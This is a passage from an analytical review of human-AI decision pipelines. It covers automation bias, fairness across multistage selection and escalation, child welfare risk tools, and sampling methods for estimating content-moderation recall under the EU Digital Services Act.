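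The study by Chanda and colleagues comes close to testing this. Physicians rated whether each cited source supported the model's answer, regardless of whether they thought the answer was correct. By majority vote, 80.2% of questions had at least one supporting source. This measure predicted accuracy, though the results for reliance are less reassuring. The model was right on 92.9% of questions with a supporting source and 65.8% of those without, and physicians' final answers were right in 87.7% and 65.5% of cases, respectively.

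| | A source seemed to support the answer | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong at first, adopted correct advice | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Right at first, gave way to wrong advice | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

Apparent support made physicians more willing to accept both correct and wrong advice. They adopted correct advice 26 percentage points more often than wrong advice without it, but only 12 points more often with it. Support still came with a net gain because supported answers were usually correct, but it did not make physicians better at spotting the wrong ones.

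The lower row is based on only 48 cases, and the study doesn't establish cause. A physician who already found an answer convincing may have been quicker to see support for it in the sources. Randomly assigning good and poor sources to the same answers would settle the question.

*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can raise trust in wrong recommendations. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking the answer easier than doing the task alone.

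The evidence that explanations help people use AI is broad but indirect. In a meta-analysis of 420 papers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found that people gained more from AI in experiments where it gave an explanation. They describe this result as exploratory because those experiments may have differed in other ways. An average gain could also come from people accepting more advice from a machine that is usually right. A more useful test would include some wrong answers with equally polished explanations and count how many people reject.

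### When people and machines beat the better of the two

Comparing a human-AI team with the person alone measures the effect of adding the AI, while comparing it with the AI alone measures the effect of adding the person. *AutoAnalysis* combines experiments on generative AI and makes both comparisons. It expresses differences as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

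Across 1,955 comparisons, human-AI teams did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, teams did worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by the same researchers, reached a similar conclusion from mostly older kinds of AI (*g* = 0.64 and −0.23, respectively).

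The physicians who answered questions on skin disease fit this pattern. The counts that Chanda and colleagues give imply that the model was right in 644 of 736 cases, or 87.5%. With its help, the physicians scored 82.6%, far above their unaided score but below what they would have scored by accepting every answer. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 randomised trial of 50 physicians in which those with access to a language model had a median diagnostic score of 76%, and those without it 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which working with AI improved physicians' diagnoses, but the teams again did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

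The averages are a poor guide to any one pipeline because results varied greatly between experiments. The 171 comparisons that included the AI alone may also not be typical of the rest. Choosing the better member after seeing the results makes that member look slightly better than it is, especially in small experiments, so part of the shortfall may be a statistical artifact. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each of three steps. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that errors at an early step can affect all the later ones.

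Despite these averages, a platform may still need human reviewers for reasons that the experiments did not measure, since they scored only speed, accuracy or quality on set tasks. Teams also came closer to beating their better member when people and AI did different parts of the task. That finding is also exploratory, but it fits the sequential model, in which a machine helps most on the cases that people would otherwise get wrong. The mammography tool, by contrast, correctly marked 82% of the cancers that most readers could find without it but only 27% of those that at least half of them missed, according to Povyakalo and colleagues. Alberdi and colleagues suggest tuning such tools to the kinds of cancer that readers overlook, even if the tool's average accuracy stays the same.

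## Fairness across several stages

A pipeline can have good average error rates and still treat some groups of people much worse than others. The basic test for this is equal opportunity, which Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed in 2016 for single decisions. It requires that people who deserve a favourable decision receive one at the same rate in every group:

$$\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,\,A=a)=\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,\,A=b)$$

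Here *Y* = 1 means a person is qualified, $\hat Y$ = 1 means the decision is favourable, and *A* is the person's group. In hiring, "qualified" means able to do the job, and in moderation it means that a post is harmless and should stay up. Each stage has its own pass rate, and equal pass rates across groups at every stage produce equal overall rates only if each stage's rate uses the right denominator.

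### Equal stages, unequal pipelines

Suppose a company hires applicants who pass both an interview screen and a hiring test. Two groups each have 100 qualified applicants, and the company evaluates each stage on all of them. Each stage passes 50 people from each group. In group A, both stages pass the same 50 people. In group B, the hiring test passes only the 50 people the interview screen rejects. Each stage satisfies equal opportunity on its own, but the full pipeline hires 50% of the qualified applicants from group A and none from group B.

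The cause is conditional dependence that differs between the groups, and even a less extreme difference can matter. In the example of 100,000 posts, suppose the 19,100 harmless posts that pass retrieval come equally from speakers of two dialects, and that the classifier and the reviewers each wrongly flag 5% of these posts in each dialect. If the two stages' errors are independent in one dialect, the platform removes about 24 of its 9,550 harmless posts. The platform removes about 241 in the other dialect if the errors there have a correlation of 0.48, as in the repeated stool tests.

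The company can see the gap by calculating the hiring test's pass rate only among qualified people who reached the test, which is 100% in group A and zero in group B. Multiplying such rates across stages doesn't require assuming independence, but small gaps compound. If qualified people in one group pass each stage at 1 + ε times the rate of those in another, they pass all *k* stages at $(1+\varepsilon)^k$ times the rate. A 5% advantage at each stage grows to 28% after five stages, and a 10% advantage grows to 61%.

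Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Pipelines*, use the same arithmetic to study corrections for known bias. They call a decision (1 + ε)-equal opportunity fair if qualified people in the minority group pass at no less than 1 + ε times the majority's rate. If an interview stage has the factor 1 + ε and a hiring stage 1 + δ, they prove that the whole pipeline has a factor of at least (1 + ε)(1 + δ), provided that three conditions hold:

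- The interview stage achieves its factor among people who are qualified for the job.
- The hiring stage achieves its factor among qualified people who had an interview.
- Nobody gets the job without an interview.

Under the last condition, each group's hiring rate equals its interview rate multiplied by its hiring rate after an interview. The result then follows from the other two conditions.

Bower and colleagues give an example in which 90 majority and 10 minority applicants are equally likely to be qualified, and a company interviews 20 people and hires 2. If minority applicants are three times as likely to get an interview, the company interviews 15 majority and 5 minority applicants and hires 1.5 and 0.5 on average. It gets the same averages by interviewing 18 and 2 and then making minority interviewees three times as likely to be hired as majority interviewees. Bower and colleagues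 suggest that the public may accept a preference in interviews more readily than one in hiring. But a later stage can't always correct an earlier one, because a company that interviews only one minority applicant can't hire two.

The interview stage often fails the first condition because the people who run it judge something other than ability to do the job, such as the quality of a résumé. Suppose each group has 100 people who could do the job. In group A, 90 of them have good résumés, but in group B only 60 do, perhaps because fewer of them had help writing one. The company interviews 80% of the people with good résumés in each group and nobody else, then hires half of the capable people it interviews. Each stage treats the groups equally by its own standard, but the company hires 36 of the capable people in group A and only 24 in group B. To find this gap, an auditor has to judge the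 interview stage by who could do the job, which is hard to establish for people who were never interviewed.

### Fair at every stage or only at the end

*The Price of Local Fairness in Multistage Selection* (Emelianov et al., 2019) compares two standards of fairness. A selection process is locally fair if, at each stage, the same share of each group's remaining candidates passes. It is globally fair if the same share of each group's original candidates passes the final stage. Local fairness implies global fairness because a group's overall pass rate is the product of its pass rates at each stage, but a process can be globally fair without being locally fair. For example, if 60% of one group and 40% of another pass the first stage, and 50% and 75% of those remaining pass the second, 30% of each group is selected.

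Most of the results presented use demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates across groups, whether or not people are qualified. The same patterns are reported for equal opportunity.

Local fairness can make a selection less accurate when early information is better for one group than for the other. Suppose a bank has 100 applicants from each of two groups, half of them creditworthy. It can interview 60 people, which reveals who is creditworthy, and must then give loans to 20 interviewees from each group. The application forms already identify the creditworthy people in group A but contain no information about creditworthiness in group B. The bank does best by interviewing 20 creditworthy people from A and 40 people from B, which yields 20 creditworthy borrowers from each. Demographic parity at the interview stage would require 30 interviews per group. Only about 15 of the 30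 interviewees from B would be creditworthy, so about 5 of the 40 loans would go to people who aren't, and precision would fall from 100% to 87.5%.

Whether the bank's best plan is fair at the interview stage also depends on the definition of fairness. The plan gives interviews to 40% of the creditworthy people in each group, so it satisfies equal opportunity but violates demographic parity.

Emelianov and colleagues define the price of local fairness as the precision of the best globally fair selection divided by that of the best locally fair one. They calculated it on three standard datasets on income, reoffending and credit, after artificially splitting the features into two stages. The price reached 1.6 in some cases, which means local fairness lowered precision by 37.5%, not the 60% given in the paper's introduction. When selections were fair only at the end, the groups' first-stage pass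 rates differed by up to 60 percentage points.

The price was generally lower when the selection could use the sensitive attribute, such as sex, from the first stage. In that case, however, a selection that was fair only at the end tended to be less fair at the first stage, presumably because it could treat the groups differently there and compensate later. These are extreme values from many combinations of features, and the model assumes perfect knowledge of how features relate to unbiased labels. The results show that the conflict can be large, but not how large it is likely to be in a working pipeline.

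Requiring fairness only in the final decision is most justified when the earlier stages matter little in themselves. An extra interview takes a loan applicant about an hour, and the bank makes fewer bad loans while both groups receive the same number of loans. Requiring equal interview rates would prevent little harm.

However, a person rejected early can still have a valid complaint when the totals for each group are equal. If qualified people in group A are less likely to get an interview, and the company makes up for it by hiring more of the group A members it does interview, those who weren't interviewed don't benefit. They have still lost a chance that equally qualified members of group B would probably have had. The complaint is stronger when an early stage is itself a burden. Emelianov and colleagues mention the New York police's stop-question-and-frisk practice as an example of selection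 in several stages. If officers stopped innocent people from one group more often and then released more of them, the final rates could be equal, but those people would still have been stopped and searched.

Stage-by-stage fairness is easier to enforce when different organisations run the stages, since each can check for fairness among the people it receives. It guarantees fairness at the end only if all the organisations define a qualified person the same way. Evaluators therefore need to measure end-to-end rates whether the standard is fairness at each stage or fairness at the end. Equal rates at a stage matter more when passing or failing that stage affects people more.

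### Similar people in different company

Equal group rates leave room for arbitrary treatment of individuals. Individual fairness instead requires that similar people receive similar treatment. If $D(u,v)$ measures how different two people are for the purpose at hand, on a scale from 0 to 1, a fair selection must satisfy

$$|\Pr(u\text{ selected})-\Pr(v\text{ selected})|\le D(u,v)$$

Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, show that two stages can each treat similar people similarly and still be arbitrarily unfair together. Suppose a company divides its applicants into two teams and tosses a coin to decide which team to hire. It then promotes everyone if it hired the first team and no one if it hired the second. Each stage is fair, because every applicant has the same chance of a job and the company treats everyone it hires alike. But members of the first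 team have a 50% chance of promotion and members of the second have none, even if their qualifications are identical.

The problem arises because the later decision depends on who else got through. In a more realistic case from the paper, a company hires a team and later promotes its best performer. If the company always places minority candidates beside a more qualified colleague, they will rarely win promotion. The company could do this maliciously or through a well-meant policy of giving each of them a mentor. An auditor who checks the stages separately would find that similar candidates had equal chances of a job and that each promotion went to the best performer, but would miss the unfairness in how the company forms the teams. Dwork and colleagues also show that comparing the average quality or average scores of teams can fail to reveal it.

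Content moderation could have the same problem if reviewers adjust to the queue they are given. In the signal-detection example, a harmless post had about a 13% chance of removal in the queue with more violations and 7% in the other. If a router sent posts in one dialect to the queue with more violations, harmless posts in that dialect would be nearly twice as likely to be removed, even though reviewers apply the same standard to every post in a queue. A platform could check for this by sending copies of the same posts to different queues.

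Fairness in the final results also depends on whether one counts all applicants or only those selected. Suppose two nearly identical candidates, with a difference *D* of 0.1, each have a 10% chance of being hired and never join the same team. Their chances of promotion over the whole pipeline may differ by up to 10 percentage points, so the company could promise promotion to one of them, if hired, and rule it out for the other. Dwork and colleagues think the comparison among people who were hired matters more when promotion comes long afterwards. When one stage immediately follows another, as with résumé screening and interviews, comparing all applicants may be enough.

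Testing the whole pipeline would catch much of this unfairness, but the test might need repeating whenever a manager changed the promotion rules. Dwork and colleagues prefer to design the early stage so that it stays fair under a range of later rules. Roughly, this requires that similar people have similar chances of ending up in each kind of team. If the later stage ignores a person's teammates, any individually fair selection is sufficient.

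All of this requires an agreed measure of who is similar to whom. Dwork and colleagues take that measure as given, but people who disagree about what counts as hate speech are unlikely to agree on one.

### Which groups benefit from escalation

Escalation can help one group more than another, even if the same confidence threshold applies to everyone. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text, chosen because models rely on misleading clues in them. They measured accuracy for each group as the models declined to decide more cases. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, when the model went from deciding every case to deciding half, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst. On a task about hair colour in photographs,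 accuracy in the worst group fell as the model declined more cases.

Doctors commonly treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model trained on chest X-rays may learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It can then miss the fluid in patients without a tube, who are most likely to be undiagnosed. If the model classifies these patients as healthy with high confidence, a rule that escalates uncertain cases won't send them to a doctor.

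Jones and colleagues explain the pattern with margins. A case's margin is the model's confidence if its decision is right, and the negative of that confidence if it is wrong. The table below assumes that the margins in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that the model decides only when its confidence is at least 1.

| Model's accuracy on all cases | Automated share | Accuracy of automatic decisions | Escaped errors, out of all the group's cases |
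|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 52% | 96% | 2.3% |
| 60% | 33% | 68% | 10.5% |
| 40% | 33% | 32% | 22.8% |

When a model declines uncertain cases, its accuracy on the cases it still decides rises for groups where it is usually right and falls for groups where it is usually wrong. The gap in this accuracy between the top and bottom groups grows from 44 points to 64.

But this gap doesn't account for the reviewers' decisions. If reviewers were always right, the final error rate would fall from 16% to 2.3% in the top group and from 60% to 22.8% in the bottom one. The difference between the groups would shrink from 44 points to about 20, but the ratio of their error rates would grow from about 4 to 10. Each group's selective risk is therefore not enough to tell whether escalation has made the pipeline fairer. That also depends on how well reviewers handle each group's cases and on whether one compares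 differences or ratios.

A fairer rule would escalate the same share of the model's errors in every group, and the same share of its correct decisions. This is a form of equalised odds, which extends equal opportunity by also requiring equal rates among people who are not qualified. Jones and colleagues compared each real rule with a hypothetical one that meets this condition and produces the same total numbers of right and wrong automatic decisions. The real rules did substantially worse in the worst groups.

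The most effective remedy tested was to train the model to have similar accuracy in every group before adding escalation. Declining uncertain cases then improved accuracy in all groups. The method needs group labels during training, which many platforms don't have.

### Child welfare workers and risk scores

Child protection agencies in the United States provide some of the best field evidence on whether people narrow or widen an algorithm's disparities. Workers receive reports of possible abuse or neglect and decide which families to investigate, often within minutes. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, they can see hundreds of items of administrative data, which a tool condenses into one risk score. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), the county's guidelines strongly encourage investigating the highest-scoring cases.

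*Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compares the workers' decisions with those the tool would have made alone. The table covers cases where the workers had a choice. It also includes a stricter hypothetical rule, derived from the paper's counts, under which only children with the highest scores, the ones labelled "mandatory", would be investigated.

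| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone, all high scores | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Tool alone, "mandatory" scores only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |

The workers' gap was smaller than the tool's at either cut-off, so the result doesn't depend on how many families the tool alone would have investigated. But the workers' gap was almost the same before the county introduced the tool, so they seem mainly to have prevented the tool from widening the gap rather than reduced the existing one.

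These rates measure demographic parity, and they don't reveal how many children in each group needed an investigation. In the original analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and workers with the tool for 46.5%. After the county supplied corrected data, the figures were 48.4% for the tool alone and 50.4% for workers with the tool, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. They also note that an investigation can influence the outcome that the tool predicts, and that workers don't share the tool's definition of success.

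In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) avoided some of these problems by running a randomised trial in another county. The trial covered 4,681 reported children. For a randomly chosen subset, teams of about five workers could consult, or ignore, a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the agency would later place the child in foster care. Grimon and Mills measured the results with hospital records, which don't depend on the agency's decisions. Children whose teams had access to the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated about as many children as before.

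The trial also found a large racial gap in the workers' unaided decisions. Among children with below-median risk scores, Black children were 60 percentage points more likely than others to face an investigation. With the tool, the rates were comparable, and Grimon and Mills detected no offsetting rise in harm. However, the sample included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children. Comparing children with the same score also assumes that the score is equally well calibrated for both groups. A separate comparison of harm among children the teams did not investigate does not require that assumption, and its result was in the same direction.

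Point estimates suggest that the tool reduced disparities in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income by 50% to 80%, but none of these reductions was statistically distinguishable from zero. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which the researchers traced to a software error.

The two studies suggest that people and tools can each correct some of the other's disparities. In Allegheny County, workers investigated fewer Black children than the tool alone would have. In the trial, access to a score reduced investigations of low-risk Black children. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers using the tool were probably also fairer than the tool alone would have been, particularly to Hispanic and low-income children. That estimate is less certain because the trial had no group in which the tool decided alone.

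Human review can widen disparities too. Grimon and Mills cite Albright (2019), in which people overrode algorithmic recommendations in ways that reinforced existing biases. In Grimon and Mills's own trial, workers had information that the tool lacked and made decisions in groups, and the tool improved equity more in larger teams. A reviewer working alone, with only a score and a few seconds to decide, might do worse.

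### Finding the stage behind a gap

Removing a stage and comparing the results can show how much that stage contributes to a gap. Biswas and Rajan (2021), in *Fair Preprocessing*, did this for 37 real machine-learning pipelines. The stages they removed prepare data instead of deciding cases, but the method applies to both. In a pipeline that predicts credit risk, women were 0.5 percentage points more likely than men to get a favourable prediction. Without two preparation steps, men were 11.7 points more likely to get one. One of the steps, which selects the most informative features, had turned favourable predictions into unfavourable ones for 3.6% of men and 1.1% of women. The result was therefore nearly equal because biases cancelled out, and replacing that step could bring the gap back.

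A moderation platform could replay past posts without the router or with a different escalation rule. Removing the reviewers' influence would be harder, because reviewers who receive different posts may judge them differently.

Tracing a gap to its source is difficult and slow. Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, surveyed fairness research and found that it concentrates on the modelling step and neglects deployment and the interactions between stages. They also asked 37 students trained in machine learning to explain harms in areas such as child welfare. The students struggled to connect the harms to plausible causes, and many proposed human oversight without considering the effects of leaving the decision to people. Outside investigators tried different sets of features to find a less discriminatory version of the lender Upstart's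 model. They found one, but Upstart had updated its model before they finished.

### Waiting time and access to appeal

Two groups can have the same final error rates while one of them waits much longer for a decision. Suppose a platform hides suspicious posts until a reviewer has checked them, and eventually approves every harmless post. It escalates 5% of harmless posts in one language, with an average wait of 2 hours, and 15% in another, with an average wait of 10 hours. Averaged over all harmless posts, the delay is 0.1 hours in the first language and 1.5 hours in the second. This difference is fifteenfold because harmless posts in the second language are escalated three times as often and then wait five times as long.

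A fair comparison of delay should include the cases that the machine decides at once. It should also report the longest waits, such as the time within which 95% of people get an answer, because an average can hide a few very long delays. Small language teams are especially at risk of long delays because they have less spare time to lose. In the simulation of Facebook's queues, average turnaround time rose sharply once a team had little spare time.

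Appeals can create a gap even when every earlier stage treats the groups equally. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 100 posts from each of two groups. Users appeal half of these removals in group A but only 10% in group B, perhaps because the form isn't in group B's language. If 90% of these appeals succeed, 55 wrongful removals remain in group A and 91 in group B. The success rate is the same for both groups, so it doesn't reflect this difference. A better measure is the share of all wrongful removals that appeals correct, which is 45% for group A and 9% for group B. To estimate it, the platform has to check a random sample of unappealed removals that is large enough for each group.

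Some people can't appeal a decision because they don't know about it. In the county that Grimon and Mills studied, families whom the agency chose not to investigate often never learned that someone had reported them. If the agency wrongly dismissed reports more often for one group, the record of appeals would not show it.

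## Estimating performance when only some cases are checked

The easiest labels for a platform to obtain are the decisions its reviewers already make, but reviewers mostly see posts that the classifier escalated. In the example of 100,000 posts, an estimate of recall based on those decisions would leave out the 280 violations among the 98,325 unreviewed posts. Medical statisticians call the resulting error "verification bias". It arises when the chance that someone checks a case depends on the result of the test being evaluated.

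### What reviewers' records leave out

If nobody checks the posts that the classifier clears, every violation on record is one that it flagged, and every harmless post on record is a false alarm. The classifier's sensitivity calculated from those records is 100% and its specificity is zero, whatever their true values. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* gives a hypothetical example of 82 patients who had two scans for lung cancer. Only the 61 with at least one positive scan had a biopsy, so nobody can say what share of the cancers the scans found.

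A few unflagged posts usually do reach reviewers, for instance through user reports. Suppose users report 400 of the unflagged posts, 40 of them violations. The records now contain 760 violations, of which the classifier flagged 720, so its sensitivity seems to be 95%. In fact, retrieval and the classifier together caught 72% of all violations. The records also understate specificity, giving 27% when the true figure is 99%. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* describes the same pattern in medical studies that leave out unverified patients.

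Extrapolating from the reported posts would make the estimate worse, because users don't report at random. One in ten reported posts is a violation. If the platform assumed the same rate for all 98,325 unflagged posts, it would estimate about 9,800 missed violations instead of 280, and a recall of 7%.

The problem also occurs outside medicine and moderation. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* examines research on how well police officers can tell whether someone has taken drugs. In two of the three studies, the toxicology tests covered only people the officers had judged to be under the influence. Those studies could count wrong accusations but not drug users the officers had judged sober.

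### How many posts to label

To estimate what it has missed, a platform has to label a random sample of the posts that nobody reviewed. If *p* is the share of violations among them and ε the permitted error as a fraction of *p*, the number of labels needed for 95% confidence is

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96}{\varepsilon}\right)^2\frac{1-p}{p}$$

In the example *p* is 0.28%, so estimating the number of missed violations to within 20% takes about 34,000 labels. That is a large part of the 98,325 posts, so the finite-population correction matters. It divides *n* by 1 + *n*/*N*, where *N* is the number of posts to sample from, and reduces the requirement to 25,000. Rarer violations require more labels. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024) calculate in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that the same 20% target takes 9,508 labels when 1% of posts are violations and 95,941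 when 0.1% are. Halving the permitted error quadruples both numbers.

Recall itself is less demanding than the count of missed violations. If *R* is the recall and *M* the number missed, a small error in *M* changes the recall by about

$$\Delta R\approx R(1-R)\,\frac{\Delta M}{M}$$

When recall is 72%, a 20% error in the estimated number of missed cases changes the recall estimate by only four percentage points. A platform needs roughly 5,200 labels to estimate its recall to within about ten percentage points.

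Stratified sampling reduces the work by dividing the posts into groups and labelling a random sample from each. Of the 280 missed violations, 180 are among the 18,325 posts that retrieval passed on and the classifier didn't flag, and 100 are among the 80,000 that retrieval dropped. If the platform finds $m_h$ violations among $n_h$ labelled posts in a group of $N_h$, its estimate of the total is

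$$\hat M=\sum_h \frac{N_h}{n_h}\,m_h$$

Thus, each violation found counts as one divided by its chance of selection. This weighting keeps the estimate right on average even if the platform samples some groups much more heavily than others. For a fixed number of labels, the estimate is most precise when $n_h$ is proportional to $N_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$, where $p_h$ is the share of violations in the group.

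| Sampling plan | Labels needed to estimate the missed violations to within 20% |
|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 25,000 |
| Two groups: retrieved and dropped | 19,600 |
| Four groups: each of these split by score | 10,400 |

For the last row, the platform also scores the dropped posts. The 2,000 highest-scoring posts in the retrieved group contain 120 of its 180 violations, and the 2,000 highest-scoring dropped posts contain 70 of their 100. This plan uses about 4,700 labels on the 78,000 lowest-scoring dropped posts, which would reveal only about two violations. Each violation found there counts as 16 in the estimate, so these posts account for more than half of the remaining uncertainty.

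The best split depends on rates that the platform doesn't yet know, so Wei and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot sample in each group first. They also recommend forming the groups by sorting posts on a classifier's score and cutting the list into equal parts. In their simulation on 1.7 million news comments, the best version of stratified sampling reduced the number of labels needed by up to half. A poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because people still supply the labels.

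### What "accuracy" means in the Digital Services Act

Since February 2024, the European Union's Digital Services Act has required online services to publish regular reports on their moderation. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, the reports include the accuracy and error rate of automated systems. But the Act doesn't define accuracy. If it has its ordinary meaning, the share of decisions that are correct, the example pipeline is 99.6% accurate, and a platform that removed nothing would be 99% accurate. Wei and colleagues built a ten-keyword filter that was nearly 95% accurate but found only 33% of toxic comments.

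Wei and colleagues argue that the law's purpose supports reporting precision and recall instead. EU law has to respect the Charter of Fundamental Rights. Precision reflects wrongful removals, which interfere with freedom of expression. Recall reflects missed hate speech, which leaves people unprotected from discrimination. The Charter also protects the freedom to conduct a business, so a reporting duty shouldn't demand a disproportionate amount of labelling. This is why they put so much work into efficient sampling.

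A platform that measures recall must also decide whether to measure it against the law or its own rules, and whether to include all visible posts or only those that users have reported. Its own rules are easier to apply, because annotators would need guidelines that translate each relevant law into criteria a person without legal training can judge before they could measure against the law.

Wei and colleagues estimated the recall of moderation for one such combination, personal attacks among all visible comments, in six Reddit forums (subreddits) in December 2022. Recall ranged from 9.9% in r/politics to 83.6% in r/legaladvice. These are upper bounds, because the researchers couldn't see the removed comments and counted every one as a personal attack. The moderators of r/legaladvice also remove many off-topic comments. If only a tenth of their removals were personal attacks, recall there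 would be about a third. The figures also combine removals by people and by software, whereas the Act requires such figures only for automated systems.

The published confidence intervals seem too narrow as well. Each estimate is based on 400 labelled comments, and only six of those from r/legaladvice were personal attacks. Wei and colleagues calculate that estimating the share of attacks in r/politics to within 20% would take 1,033 labels, yet their interval from 400 labels extends only 8% on each side. Their sample-size calculation implies about 32%, which would put recall in r/politics between roughly 8% and 14%. This wider interval still supports the conclusion that moderators there leave most personal attacks in place.

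### The first harmonised reports

The European Commission has since introduced a common template. The first reports to use it appeared in February 2026, and a second round followed in August. Although the Commission says in *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026) that the volume of moderation decisions is now easy to compare across platforms, error rates are much harder to compare.

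Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the first-round figures for eight large platforms, covering July to December 2025. The last column of the table below is not in their paper. It gives the share of violations that the test cases must have contained if all three reported figures describe the same cases. With *A* for accuracy, *P* for precision and *R* for recall, that share is

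$$\pi=\frac{1-A}{1-2R+R/P}$$

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1.1% |
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
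| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| YouTube (advertisements) | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | about 59% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |

YouTube's recall of 0.15% for user content is far below TikTok's 93.8%, but the two figures probably come from different kinds of test. TikTok's numbers imply that nearly all of its test cases were violations, a much higher share than among the videos people upload. One explanation is that the test consisted mainly of videos the system had already flagged, in which case verification bias would account for much of the high recall. For the platforms that reported the lowest recall, the implied share of violations is closer to what a random sample of posts might contain. YouTube's accuracy doesn't show that its system detects violations, since a system that flagged nothing would also be 98.9% accurate on its test cases.

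This reasoning would fail if a platform averaged its figures over several categories or defined accuracy differently. Snapchat must have done something like this, because a precision of 94% and a recall of 95% on one set of cases would imply an accuracy of at least 88%. The template also requires separate figures for each of the EU's 24 official languages, which could reveal weak moderation in smaller languages. Trujillo and colleagues found that Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, Pinterest gave them by neither language nor country, and X covered only seven languages.

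Outside researchers can check such claims if a platform publishes its decisions, as Bluesky does. In the audit by Singh and colleagues, Bluesky's overall recall was 22%, but it differed greatly between labels applied automatically and those applied by people. Of the 27 unsafe posts in the random sample, ten belonged under automatic labels, and Bluesky had caught six of them. The other 17 needed a label that people apply, and it had caught none. Singh and colleagues point out that moderators usually look only at posts that someone has reported or that otherwise come to their attention. The sample is too small for a precise figure in either group. Estimating even the overall recall to within ten percentage points would take about 2,500 random posts instead of 1,000. But because the sampling method is public, readers can work out how uncertain the result is, which they can't do from the platforms'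 reported figures alone.

### Daily measurement at Pinterest

Pinterest measures how much violating content its users still see. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that has run every day for over a year. It estimates the share of views that go to violating posts, so a post with a million views counts a million times as much as a post with one. If $C_i$ is the number of views of sampled post *i*, $Y_i$ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and $p_i$ is the chance of drawing the post, the estimate is

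$$\hat\theta=\frac{\sum_i C_iY_i/p_i}{\sum_i C_i/p_i}$$

The chance of drawing a post is proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score from Pinterest's safety models. In production, this put 6 to 11 times as many violations into the sample as drawing by views alone. As in stratified sampling, dividing by $p_i$ removes the bias from this uneven sampling. If the risk scores go out of date, the estimate stays right on average but becomes less precise.

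Relying too heavily on the scores when choosing a sample can make the estimate less precise. Dobi and colleagues simulated 300,000 posts, about 0.5% of them violations, and drew samples of 10,000. Sampling by risk score made the confidence interval 46% narrower. Raising the score to the fourth power increased violations to a fifth of the sample, but the interval became 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. A few posts with low scores still entered the sample, and each had so much weight that it could greatly change the estimate.

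A language model labels the sampled posts, at less than a tenth of the cost of human review by the company's account. When violations are rare, its false alarms matter more than its misses. If the model catches a share *r* of violations and wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless posts, the measured prevalence is

$$\theta_L=r\theta+f(1-\theta)$$

A model with *r* = 90% and *f* = 0.1% would flag 350 of the 98,325 unreviewed posts in the example, 252 of them real violations and 98 false ones, when the true number of violations is 280. With *f* = 1%, it would flag about 1,230. Solving the equation for θ gives a correction, $\theta=(\theta_L-f)/(r-f)$, but this works only if the platform knows *f* precisely. If the platform had estimated the 1% from 1,000 harmless posts, the 95% confidence interval for *f* would run from about 0.4% to 1.6%, and the corrected number of violations could be anything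 from zero to about 950.

Pinterest therefore puts more effort into checking the model than into correcting it. Before a measurement goes live, the model must perform well enough on a "gold set" labelled by policy experts, and its results must be close enough to the majority vote of three human reviewers. Afterwards, people label a random part of each day's sample, drawn with the same known probabilities, and the team repeats the gold-set test on new cases. If the measured prevalence jumps, the model relabels the same posts, and experts examine the violations that contributed most before anyone accepts the change as real. Pinterest applies the correction only when the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the gap between the model and people approaches the smallest change the company wants to detect.

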